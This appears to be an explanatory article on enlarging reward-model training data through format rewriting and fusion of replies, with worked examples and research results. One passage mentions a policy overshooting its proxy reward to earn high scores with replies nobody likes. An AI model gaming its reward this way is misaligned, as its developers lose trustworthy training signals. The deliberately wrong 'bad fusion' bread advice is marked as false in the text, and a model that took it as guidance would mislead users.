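# Reformatting and fusing model replies to enlarge reward-model training data

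## What does a reward model learn from, and why make extra replies?

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a number instead of text. Given a prompt and one reply, it produces a score that predicts how much people would like the reply. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of chatbot training that uses opinions about replies rather than example answers to copy. Asking a person to judge every reply would take far too long, so the reward model scores the replies instead.

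To train a reward model, developers need many replies for people to compare. Most come directly from language models. Two techniques use a language model, called the augmenting model, to make more replies from existing ones. In format rewriting, the model changes a reply's layout or style, such as by turning prose into a list, but is meant to keep the content. In fusion, it writes one new reply based on several replies to the same prompt.

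### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt, two replies, and a label that marks one reply as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). The labels come from human annotators or from a judge model, a language model instructed to pick the better reply. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes both sources in its account of the standard recipe.

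A label says only which reply won, whereas the reward model has to produce a score for each reply on its own. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the two. In the version that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through, every reply has a hidden positive strength p, and the first reply beats the second with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r turns this into a function of the gap between the scores:

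P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The training loss for the pair is −ln P, which is small when the model gives the chosen reply a clearly higher score.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, so the probability that the chosen reply is preferred is 1/1.45, or 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result as 1.2 and 0.4, because only the gap enters the formula. So a reward model trained this way learns to rank the kinds of replies its developers show it, not how good a reply is in absolute terms.

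The size of the correction also depends on the gap between the two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weighting factor as 1 − P, which is 0.31 for the worked pair, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and about 0.05 when the chosen reply leads by 3 points. The model therefore learns almost nothing from pairs it already separates with confidence and a good deal from near-ties. This matters for synthetic replies because a reply and its rewrite will often have nearly equal scores, so a careless label on such a pair produces a sizeable correction.

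### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N replies to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model that writes the replies. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) sampled eight replies to each test prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and used its own reward model to pick one. Two other reward models then judged the pick, and the average over all eight replies gave the baseline for choosing at random.

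The policy is the language model that developers train to earn high scores. It writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what people want, so the policy can overshoot and earn high scores with replies that nobody likes.

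Mistakes in the reward model are probably more dangerous in policy training than in best-of-N, which can only select from what the model already writes. Over thousands of updates, training can move the policy towards a style that was rare or absent in the preference pairs, and the reward model's scores for that style are little better than guesses.

### Why the candidate pool matters

The candidate pool is the set of all replies to one prompt from which developers draw preference pairs. The easiest way to fill it is to sample the same model several times. But two samples from one model usually share a structure, a tone, a rough length and many of their facts, so the reward model can learn only from the few ways they differ. If every reply in the pool is three paragraphs of prose, the labels give no information about whether a table would have been better, yet the reward model will still score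 any table it is given.

Theorem 2 in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also gives a reason to expect trouble here. It shows that when real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution that the replies came from. Real preferences very likely don't fit exactly, since one number per reply cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More labels from the same pool would not remove the dependence. The theorem does not establish how large the effect is or which pool would be best.

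Similar replies are also harder to label. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, when reply quality follows a bell curve, two replies to the same prompt are expected to be closer in quality than two replies to different prompts. The paper therefore argues for comparing replies across prompts. A developer who only compares replies to the same prompt could take the result as a reason to collect replies that vary more in quality.

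In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' replies are in the values they express. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies to everyday prompts, and ran 21 language models on the same prompts. People's choices varied widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and an emphasis on economic and physical security. The models' English replies clustered around secular, self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the human preferences. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably widen the range.

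The study's example is a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some users want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want a secular reply. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, no amount of labelling will reveal that anyone prefers it. The study is about values, not layout, but the same reasoning applies to any trait missing from the pool of replies.

### Sampling from many models

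The usual remedy is to collect replies from several models. In an early example, *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) drew replies from Qwen models of different sizes under different sampling settings. Annotators scored the replies, and the team used the scores to form pairs. They wrote that variety makes annotation easier and improves the reward model, but they offered this as a rationale, not a measured effect.

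Still, their accuracy figures suggest that what a reward model learns can apply mainly to replies like those it trained on. Training on these pairs raised the model's accuracy on held-out pairs of Qwen replies from 62.7% to 74.8%. On a set of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%, and on test sets from OpenAI and Stanford it barely changed. The prompts and labelling rules also differed between these sets, so differences in the replies may not fully explain the results.

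Mixed pools have since become more deliberate. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a small pool with five replies to each of 4,000 prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at low temperature supplies a strong, steady reply. A 7-billion-parameter model supplies one ordinary reply and one more random one, and a Llama model from Meta adds a reply from another model family. A 1.5-billion-parameter model supplies a weak reply that doesn't have to be deliberately degraded.

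*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a large pool of roughly 30 models from more than 10 families, with between 3 billion and 1 trillion parameters, partly to avoid pairs that are too similar. Its 1,331 pairs are for testing reward models in law, not training them, but the same concern about the pool applies to training data. Strong closed models wrote a larger share of the chosen replies and mid-sized models a larger share of the rejected ones, so a reply's authorship became a clue to its label. The chosen replies were also a third longer on average.

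An experiment in *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage such a clue can do. The researchers trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy. They took eight replies per prompt from a pool of 17 models, four from the model being trained and four from outside models. Training on pairs that matched one of the model's own replies with an outside reply scored 1.4 points higher on average across benchmarks than training on pairs of outside replies, and 2.6 points higher than training on pairs of the model's own replies.

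He and colleagues then kept the same mixture but made all the policy's own replies the chosen ones and all the outside replies the rejected ones. The average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4, and to 15.9 when the sides were swapped. They suspect that the model learned surface patterns that reveal the source. For the swapped setup, they also blame DPO itself, which lowers the likelihood of the policy's own replies when these are always rejected. A reward model would avoid this second problem but could still learn the surface patterns. Mixing sources seems to help as long as the source does not predict the label, and the same condition applies to replies from an augmenting model because they add another source.

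Sampling from many models requires access to them and the compute to run them, and the models may not differ in the way a developer needs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that different language models give similar replies to open-ended prompts. Zhang and colleagues got better results for values by asking a single model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values. The share of four-reply sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing security-minded values rose from 30% to 53%. Policies that they steered or trained with such sets learned people's differing preferences much better than policies that used ordinary samples from 21 models.

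### Reusing the replies at hand

Format rewriting and fusion use that idea, but start from replies that the developer already has and may have labelled. In *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate two operations on training data in general: rewriting, which improves wording and structure, and augmentation, which adds variety. Format rewriting for reward models uses rewriting to add variety.

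An instruction for a content-preserving rewrite appears in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026). The augmenting model must keep all factual content, stance and conclusions, and may add only stylistic material such as a polite opening. The paper's example is a reply about tacos which claims that some places call them burritos. A faithful rewrite has to keep that dubious claim, because a corrected version would be a better reply and no longer the same reply in another dress. (The rewrites in that paper train an auxiliary component called a prompt decoder.)

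*LM-mixup* (2025) uses a method related to fusion. It trains a small Qwen model to turn several low-quality texts into one high-quality text, with rewards for the quality of the result, its closeness in meaning to a reference text, and adherence to a fixed output format. The paper is about improving text data in general and contains no reward-model result that would settle whether fusion helps here.

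Either technique multiplies the pairs quickly. Four replies to a prompt give 6 pairs. Add a rewrite of each and one fused reply, and the nine replies give 36:

| Pair | Number | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two original replies | 6 | Content, plus whatever style happens to vary |
| An original and its own rewrite | 4 | Format |
| An original and the rewrite of a different reply | 12 | Content and format |
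| Two rewrites | 6 | Content |
| The fused reply and any other reply | 8 | Content, and usually style |

The table assumes that all rewrites keep their content perfectly and use the same new format. Even then, the 36 pairs provide far fewer than 36 independent pieces of evidence. If replies A and B have rewrites A′ and B′, their content is compared four times, as A–B, A–B′, A′–B and A′–B′, so 24 of the 36 pairs repeat the original six comparisons. If the developer copies the old labels across, an annotator's mistake about A and B enters the data four times.

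OpenAI met a milder form of this problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked 4 to 9 replies per prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, and that the reward model overfits when developers shuffle them into the data as if they were unrelated. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than one with 6. The same weighting makes sense for synthetic replies because it stops a heavily augmented prompt from dominating, though it doesn't add new judgements.

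### Three reasons to add replies

Developers can have quite different reasons for making extra replies. One is to widen coverage by training the reward model on tables, lists, and both short and long replies, so that its scores for them are based on examples. For this purpose, the model should also learn people's real preferences about format.

Extra replies are also meant to teach the reward model to ignore format. If the chosen replies in the data happen to contain more bullet points, bullet points become a spurious feature, a trait that correlates with the label without making a reply better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counters this with pairs labeled as ties, which train the model to give both replies equal scores.

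The same paper also pursues the third aim, to supply better or worse replies on purpose. An augmenting model improves one quality of a rejected reply or degrades one quality of a chosen reply, while trying to hold everything else constant. The direction of the change determines which version is labeled as better. Fusion often serves this aim too, in the hope that combining the best parts of several replies will produce one better than any of them.

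The aims of coverage and indifference to format can conflict over a single rewrite. Suppose an augmenting model turns a paragraph of cooking instructions into numbered steps without changing any facts. Many cooks would find the steps easier to follow. A developer who wants coverage should let annotators record that preference. A developer who wants indifference to format would mark the two versions as equal, which would train the reward model to ignore a difference that people care about.

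## How is a reply rewritten in another format without changing its content?

The rewrite must keep the content of the original, whether developers want wider coverage or a reward model whose scores don't depend on format. If the rewrite drops a fact, the two replies in the pair differ in content, and the label trains the reward model on a difference that nobody intended. To produce a rewrite, the developer picks a source reply and a target format, instructs the augmenting model, checks the result, and keeps or discards it.

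### Picking a reply and a format

Not every reply suits every format. A table works for a reply that compares three phones by price, weight and battery life. A one-sentence answer has nothing to put in rows and columns, so an augmenting model will probably pad it to make a table. Each format also makes certain errors more likely, and the ones to watch for are listed below, without measured rates.

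| Target format | What it suits | Likely slip |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Explanations and arguments | A linking word such as "because" asserts a connection that the source left open |
| List | Steps and separate items | The reasons that connect one item to the next disappear |
| Table | Several things compared on the same points | Conditions don't fit in a cell, and empty cells invite invention |
| Headed Markdown | Long replies on several topics | A new heading overstates what stands under it |
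| Plain text | Channels that can't display Markdown | Emphasis and nesting disappear |
| JSON | Data for a program to read | "About 40" becomes 40 |

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem with sentiment in *RATE*, a method for measuring which traits a reward model responds to. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o make chatbot replies more positive or more negative. One reply asked whether the user wanted folded clothes to be always the same size or perfectly square, which has no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, it was about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". The team looked for such cases by eye. A developer who rewrites formats can also check a few dozen samples per format by eye and leave out the kinds of reply that don't fit.

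### Edits by rule and rewrites by model

Some format changes don't need a language model. A short program can remove bold type from a Markdown reply by deleting the pairs of asterisks around the bold words. The result is easy to check, because the two versions must contain the same words in the same order. The program's errors are few and predictable. It may delete asterisks from a formula or a piece of code, or remove the bold type from a warning that a reader must not miss.

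Turning a paragraph into a list requires deciding where each item begins, which a language model can do but a rule can't. However, the model can also change anything else in the reply. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever trait they had asked it to change. These corrections don't alter the meaning, but a reward model may well score the cleaner text higher.

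Developers can combine the two methods. The augmenting model turns the reply into JSON once, someone checks that version, and a program then produces the list, the table and the plain text from it. Content errors can enter only at the first step, and the formats produced by the program all share the same facts. A model still has to write any version in flowing prose.

### What the instruction forbids

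Published rewriting prompts differ mainly in what they keep fixed. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge whether a text matches a particular person's writing style. They made some of their chosen replies by lightly editing the person's own text. Their prompt says to "replace exactly 5 to 6 individual words only" with close synonyms. It forbids adding or removing words, or changing sentence structure, punctuation, word order, nouns, names or numbers.

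GPT-4o rated the edited texts 9.39 out of 10 for similarity to the person's writing. Other texts by the same person scored 9.41, and a model's attempts to imitate the style scored 5.89. These ratings measure style and don't show that the meaning survived. The prompt steers the replacements towards adjectives, adverbs and verbs, which are often the words that express doubt. A replacement can therefore change the claim, for example by turning "usually" into "always" instead of a closer match such as "often".

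In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for three rewrites of each reference answer in a dataset. They told the model not to add or remove information or change the logical order, and asked for versions that are "semantically equivalent but lexically different". They used the rewrites to measure how much probability a policy gave to differently worded correct answers during reinforcement learning, not to train a reward model.

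After removing duplicates, Huang and colleagues checked 2,000 of the rewrites by hand and judged all of them valid. This result may not carry over to long replies, which have more content that a rewrite could lose than a single number does. Two reference answers in the paper's case studies are "154.55 nm" and "0.00837 M".

Format rewriting needs nearly the reverse of the PersRM-R1 prompt, because the layout has to change while the wording should stay the same as far as the new format allows. The prompt could specify a bulleted list that keeps every claim, number, condition and expression of doubt, in the original words where possible. It should also forbid corrections, since models tend to fix errors they detect.

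When a reply was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so Reber and colleagues also instructed the model not to answer such questions. In one example from their paper, the assistant originally says that it doesn't understand "task rabbit" and asks the user to explain. The rewrite, which was only supposed to be more positive, opens with "Certainly!" and describes the Task Rabbit service.

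### One reply in three formats

Suppose a user asks how long to boil eggs, and the source reply is this:

> Boil eggs for 6 minutes if you want soft yolks, or 10 minutes for firm ones. At high altitude, both take longer.

The augmenting model returns a list:

- Soft yolks: boil for 6 minutes
- Firm yolks: boil for 10 minutes
- At high altitude: boil for longer

It also returns a JSON version:

`{"boil_minutes": {"soft_yolk": 6, "firm_yolk": 10}, "at_high_altitude": "longer"}`

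And it returns a table:

| Yolk | Boiling time |
|---|---|
| Soft | 6 minutes |
| Firm | 10 minutes |

The table is tidy and both numbers are right, but the note about altitude has gone. A cook in La Paz, some 3,600 metres up, would end up with underdone eggs. Worked through by hand, the common checks give these results:

| Check | List | JSON | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Pass | Pass | Pass |
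| Claim-by-claim comparison | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Entailment from original to rewrite | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Entailment from rewrite to original | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Length compared with the original | 82% | 55% | 41% |

Answer matching checks only the final answer, here the numbers 6 and 10. It works well for a maths problem with one correct result, but it misses the fault in the table because the altitude note isn't part of either number.

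In a claim-by-claim comparison, a person or a judge model splits the source reply into single claims and looks for each one in the rewrite. The egg reply contains three claims, but the table has only two of them. Checking the rewrite's claims against the source reply finds any that the augmenting model added. This method shows which claim is missing, so the developer can ask for a repair. It also takes the most work, since a long reply may contain dozens of claims.

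An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. Testing whether the rewrite follows from the original checks for additions, and testing whether the original follows from the rewrite checks for omissions. Without the altitude note, "6 minutes" is strictly a stronger claim than the source reply made, so a very careful reader would fail the table in both directions. An entailment model will probably miss the stronger claim, but the second test should catch the omission because nothing in the table supports the sentence about altitude.

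In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) already tested entailment in both directions for an early Google system that rewrote text on request. A rewrite had to score at least 0.7 each way and change enough of the wording. If the request was to shorten the text, the rewrite could be no longer than 60% of the original. The team used rewrites that passed as chosen replies and those that failed as rejected ones, so they could build pairs for a reward model without any human ranking.

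Those thresholds don't transfer directly to format rewriting. Shu and colleagues removed format-only edits, such as adding bold type, from their Wikipedia data, and their rule required heavy rewording, which a format rewrite should avoid. The 0.7 cut-off may also reject some sound rewrites, since formal versions written by people in their benchmark averaged only 0.87 on the test of whether the original entails the rewrite. Tables and JSON are harder to test because entailment models learn mostly from ordinary sentences. A program can reduce this problem by first turning each row or field into a sentence.

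Length limits are the crudest check. In the egg example, a minimum of 60% would reject the faithful JSON along with the faulty table, and a minimum of 50% would separate them only by chance. Dropping a six-word note from a 300-word reply shortens it by 2%, which no sensible limit would catch. Length limits are still useful because they take almost no compute and catch gross failures, such as a rewrite that stops halfway or adds three paragraphs of advice.

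### Keeping or discarding the result

It makes sense to run the checks that need the least compute first. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote worked solutions to maths problems in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, a program checked whether the final answer was still correct before a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, examined the reasoning. They were preparing data to fine-tune policies, so their results don't show how rewrites affect a reward model.

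With fixed prompts, between 53% and 70% of rewrites passed the check, depending on the prompting method and on which of three small models (1 to 7 billion parameters) did the rewriting. The team then trained the rewriters with reinforcement learning, giving no reward to rewrites that failed, which raised the pass rates to between 60% and 77%. A stronger model would probably fail less often, and changing a paragraph to a list may also be easier than rewriting a mathematical argument.

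When a rewrite failed, Wang and colleagues used the original solution instead, so that every problem stayed in the training set. For preference data, the original is already in the candidate pool, so the developer can delete the failed rewrite or ask for another. However, rewrites probably fail most often on replies full of conditions and exceptions, so deleting the failures will leave a disproportionate share of simple replies and few careful answers in the new format for training the reward model.

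The check also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the judge model's verdicts on reasoning with human ones. Suppose 30 of 100 rewrites are faulty, and a check catches 80% of those and passes every sound one. The developer then keeps 76 rewrites, of which six, or about 8%, are faulty. The developer can estimate the real figure only by reading a random sample of the rewrites that passed.

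### Why RATE rewrites twice

Content checks test for changes in meaning, so they will pass a rewrite that also corrects the spelling, sounds more formal or adds a polite opening. Any of these changes may affect a reward model's score. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) is meant to remove such side effects from the comparison by rewriting each reply a second time.

Reber and colleagues wanted to know how much a trait such as length or sentiment changes a reward model's score. The simplest method is to take the average score of replies with the trait and subtract the average score of replies without it. But this difference also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the trait. If negative replies in the data also have more typos, the effect of the typos is counted as an effect of negativity. Comparing each reply with its own rewrite is better because the topic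 and most of the content stay the same, though the result still includes the effects of anything else the rewriting model changed.

The paper demonstrates this with film reviews. The researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, a trait that shouldn't matter to a reward model. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. From these two scores alone, an opening vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, as it should if the opening vowel doesn't matter.

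The same method can compare lists with prose. Let R(y) be the score of reply y, and let list(y) and prose(y) be its rewrites in those formats. For a reply that starts as prose, the estimated effect of the list format is

R(list(y)) − R(prose(list(y)))

For a reply that starts as a list, it is

R(list(prose(y))) − R(prose(y))

Neither formula uses the original reply's score. Both texts being compared come from the augmenting model, so both should show its habits. RATE averages the effects separately for replies that started as prose and replies that started as lists, then weights each average by that group's share of the data. If the average effect is 0.1 for 800 prose replies and 0.4 for 200 lists, the overall effect is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The separate averages are worth reporting too, because they can differ substantially.

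The method rests on two assumptions. One is that the augmenting model's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It must be just as likely to fix a typo when it writes a list as when it writes prose. The other is that the score is a sum:

R = A(format, unchanged content) + B(unwanted changes)

Under these assumptions, B has the same expected value for both rewrites and cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the effect of the format on A. B doesn't cancel when an original is compared with a single rewrite, because the original's B still includes its own typos and quirks. Reber and colleagues prove that when the assumptions hold, their estimate is correct on average and grows more precise with more data. They don't claim that real rewrites always meet the assumptions.

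Tests in which the researchers could predict the answer support double rewriting. As they added more typos to reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose scores should depend little on length, and gradually strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data. Both methods estimated small effects, but only the double-rewrite estimate stayed steady. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

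### Where the cancellation fails

The assumption about direction is hard to meet for format, because turning prose into a list removes linking words and turning a list into prose adds them. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel, and RATE counts them as part of the effect of the list format. That may be what a developer wants if "format" includes the way sentences connect, but it is an error if the developer only meant the bullet points.

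Whether lost content affects the score difference between two rewrites depends on when it is lost. If the egg table omits the altitude note, a prose version made from that table will lack it too, so the two rewrites match even though both contain less than the source reply. If the table keeps the note but the prose version drops it, the score difference partly reflects the missing fact. A developer should therefore compare the two rewrites with each other as well as with the source.

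The assumption that the score is a sum can also fail. Suppose the augmenting model often puts key terms in bold. A reward model might score bold terms higher in a list, where they help the reader find an item, and lower in a paragraph. The same unwanted change would then raise one score and lower the other, and subtracting the scores would add the two errors together instead of cancelling them.

Sometimes the second rewrite doesn't fully restore the trait. In one of the paper's examples, the source reply briefly states the advantages of solid-state drives. GPT-4o's longer version put the points on separate lines and explained them, and the score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened this version, it kept the tidier layout, and the score fell only to 0.163. Double rewriting therefore cuts the apparent effect of length from 0.040 to 0.010. Some of that correction is right, because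 the layout had changed along with the length. But the shortened version still explained a point that the original had only named, so the correction probably also removed some of the real effect of length.

The most serious limit for training data is that the errors cancel only on average. A thousand pairs can give the correct average effect even if many also differ in tone or detail. A reward model learns from each pair and its label, so errors that cancel in a measurement can still add noise to training. Reber and colleagues built RATE to measure reward models, not to train them, and they acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite remains subjective. Double rewriting can match a pair more closely, but the pair still needs the content checks.

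### When format is part of the answer

Reformatting a reply can make it better or worse even when every fact stays the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of replies that differed mainly in one trait, such as list formatting. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per trait. The models tested picked the more structured version about 90% of the time. People must have preferred it in most cases too, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half for vague replies and for jargon.

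These replies answered single-sentence questions from a public chatbot site, and people may like lists less when they ask about a personal problem or request an argument. Even so, a tie label would be wrong for many of these pairs.

Some format changes clearly make a reply worse, and no survey is needed to show it. If the user asked for a table, a prose version fails the task, however accurate it is. A rewrite also fails if it turns JSON that another program has to read into prose, or if it removes a poem's line breaks. Changing the indentation of Python code can stop it from working. A task can also require plain text, since many messaging systems show Markdown's asterisks and hash signs as they are.

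Content checks won't catch these failures, because the content is intact. Developers need to look at the prompt before choosing a target format. A search for words such as "table", "JSON" and "bullet points" finds most explicit requests, and a program can test whether a JSON reply is valid. Implied requirements are harder to find. Someone who asks for a wedding speech to read aloud hasn't mentioned formatting, but would have little use for a version with headings and bullet points.

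## How are several replies combined into one?

The augmenting model combines the sound parts of several replies to the same prompt and leaves out the rest. It can use a good paragraph from a reply that is poor overall. The fused reply should therefore have better content than any of its sources, whereas a rewrite should keep the content of its source. Fusion leaves more room for error than a change of layout, and the result can't be checked against a single original.

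*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the ways of using several replies into selection, which picks one of them, and fusion, which merges them. Best-of-N, which keeps only the highest-scoring reply, is a form of selection. In fusion, a model F reads the prompt x and all the replies y₁ to y_N together and generates a new text, F(x, y₁, …, y_N). This text can be better than every original reply, which is impossible with best-of-N, but it can also be worse than all of them.

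### From N replies to one

The developer samples N replies to a prompt from one or more models. A program shuffles and numbers the replies, then combines them with the prompt in a single instruction. The augmenting model compares the replies, identifies the sound parts, resolves any contradictions and writes one new reply.

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) published a complete instruction of this kind for their method, Fusion-of-N, in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*. The model first writes a short comparison of the replies' strengths and weaknesses in content, language quality and responsibility, then a reply that "combines the best aspects of each of them while avoiding the weaknesses". This reply should answer the prompt, sound natural to a native speaker and concentrate on relevant, accurate information. The model must ignore unsafe replies and put the final text in double square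 brackets so that a program can remove the comparison. In early trials, the team found it important to tell the model to leave out the worst parts as well as keep the best. They did not otherwise tune the instruction.

Shuffling the replies helps because their order has some influence on the fused reply. Khairi and colleagues traced the text of fused replies back to its sources and found that the first two replies in the list had contributed slightly more than the later ones.

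The instruction contains no rule for resolving contradictions between replies, so the augmenting model may follow the majority of replies, its own knowledge or the best-argued reply. A developer can add a rule, such as omitting a disputed claim unless the model is confident it is true.

### Three replies about stale bread

Suppose a user asks how to stop bread from going stale. Reply A is correct but thin:

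> Keep it wrapped at room temperature, not in the fridge, and freeze what you can't finish.

Reply B is much fuller, but its advice about the fridge is false:

> Bread goes stale mostly because its starch hardens into crystals. A loaf stays soft longest in the fridge. You can also slice it and freeze it for up to three months. A few minutes in a hot oven will soften a stale loaf for a while.

Reply C is well organised:

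> - Next two days: keep the loaf wrapped on the counter
> - Later: slice it and freeze it

Best-of-N has to take one of these as it stands. A good fusion uses all three:

> Bread goes stale mostly because its starch hardens into crystals.
> - Next two days: keep the loaf wrapped on the counter, not in the fridge, where it goes stale faster
> - Later: slice it and freeze it for up to three months
> - Already stale: warm it in a hot oven for a few minutes to soften it for a while

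A bad fusion differs in only one line:

> Bread goes stale mostly because its starch hardens into crystals.
> - Next two days: keep the loaf wrapped in the fridge, where it stays soft longest
> - Later: slice it and freeze it for up to three months
> - Already stale: warm it in a hot oven for a few minutes to soften it for a while

The bad fusion is arguably worse than reply B, because the false advice now has reply C's clear layout and looks more trustworthy.

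The content checks for rewrites give the wrong result here. If a developer requires every claim in the fused reply to appear in at least one source, the bad fusion passes because its fridge advice comes from reply B. The good fusion fails because none of the sources states that bread goes stale faster in the fridge. That claim is true, but the augmenting model must have added it from its own knowledge. Comparing a fused reply with its sources shows where each claim came from, but the developer still has to check disputed and added claims against the facts.

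### Earlier systems

*LLM-Blender* (2023) already combined ranking and fusion. One model compared the candidate replies in pairs and ranked them. A second model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5, received the prompt and the top few replies, for example three, and wrote a new one. Each model needed its own training. Ranking keeps the weakest replies away from the second model, but also discards any good passages in them.

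Mixture-of-Agents (2024) fuses replies repeatedly. Khairi and colleagues describe it as several models working in layers, with the reply improving from one layer to the next. They present their own method as a simpler case with one model and one round of fusion. They also cite later work which warns that Mixture-of-Agents may perform poorly when its inputs are low-quality.

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from machine translation, where reference translations make quality easier to measure. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) compared combining candidate translations with picking one of them. For English to German, combining did better at every pool size from 5 to 200 candidates. With 5, 10 or 25 candidates, it matched an "oracle" that chose a candidate using the reference translation.

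### Fusion-of-N against best-of-N

Khairi and colleagues at Cohere Labs presented their comparison of fusion and best-of-N at ICLR 2026. Both methods always received the same candidate replies. The main test used 498 difficult open-ended prompts in each of 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4o judged whether each reply beat one from Google's Gemini 2.5.

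The first experiment tested fusion at test time, without any training. The team sampled five replies per prompt from either Command A, Cohere's 111-billion-parameter model, or the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B. Command A then fused the five replies into one, while for best-of-N an in-house reward model picked one of the five. With Command A's replies, fusion's win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was on average 3.8 points higher than best-of-N's. Fusion was behind in two languages, by 3.5 points in Chinese and 1 point in Arabic. With Aya's replies, fusion was ahead in all 11 languages, by 8 points on average.

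Aya's gain was probably larger partly because Command A fused its replies. Command A is about 14 times Aya's size and could repair or replace weak passages, whereas best-of-N could only return one of Aya's own replies. The smaller gain with Command A's replies is a fairer estimate of fusion's benefit, because the same model wrote and fused them.

Fusion also did better in translation from English into the other ten languages, where the paper's headline figure is a gain of 3.7 points on an automatic quality score. In German, Russian and Chinese, the fused translations beat even the best single candidate, which the team identified using the reference translation.

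The second experiment used fusion to make training data. Five models each wrote one reply to every prompt: Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Command A. The prompts were 10,000 English prompts from a public dataset and their machine translations into nine languages. The team then fine-tuned one copy of a 111-billion-parameter model on the fused replies and another on the best-of-N winners. On open-ended prompts, the fusion-trained copy beat Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the best-of-N copy and 22.8% for the model before fine-tuning. In translation, the fusion-trained copy scored 83.8 and the best-of-N copy 83.0. With reasoning prompts added to the training data, the fusion-trained copy answered 54.2% of geography questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for best-of-N.

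A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, didn't benefit in the same way. After fine-tuning, fusion was half a point ahead of best-of-N in translation but 0.7 points behind on open-ended prompts, and it lost to best-of-N in direct comparisons in every language. Best-of-N also did better on school maths problems, leading in six of seven languages at test time and by just over a point after fine-tuning. Reward models have usually been trained on plenty of maths, which may help explain this lead. Khairi and colleagues suggest that problems with a single correct answer may not suit fusion, or may need a specially trained augmenting model.

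All these results concern answers or fine-tuned policies. The experiments used a reward model only to pick the best-of-N winners and score replies, and never trained one on fused replies. The open-ended results rely on GPT-4o's judgement, so any bias it has toward the style of fused replies would affect them.

### Weak, few or similar candidates

To find out which candidates are needed for fusion, Khairi and colleagues varied the candidate pool and measured the synthetic replies directly. The table shows how often these replies beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 prompts, averaged over ten languages. A single reply from Command A won 57.9% of the time.

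| Candidate pool | Best-of-N | Fusion | Lead of fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply from each of five models | 61.0% | 65.4% | 4.4 points |
| The same, with a 4B Gemma model instead of the 27B one | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |
| Four models, without Kimi K2 | 60.2% | 62.9% | 2.7 points |
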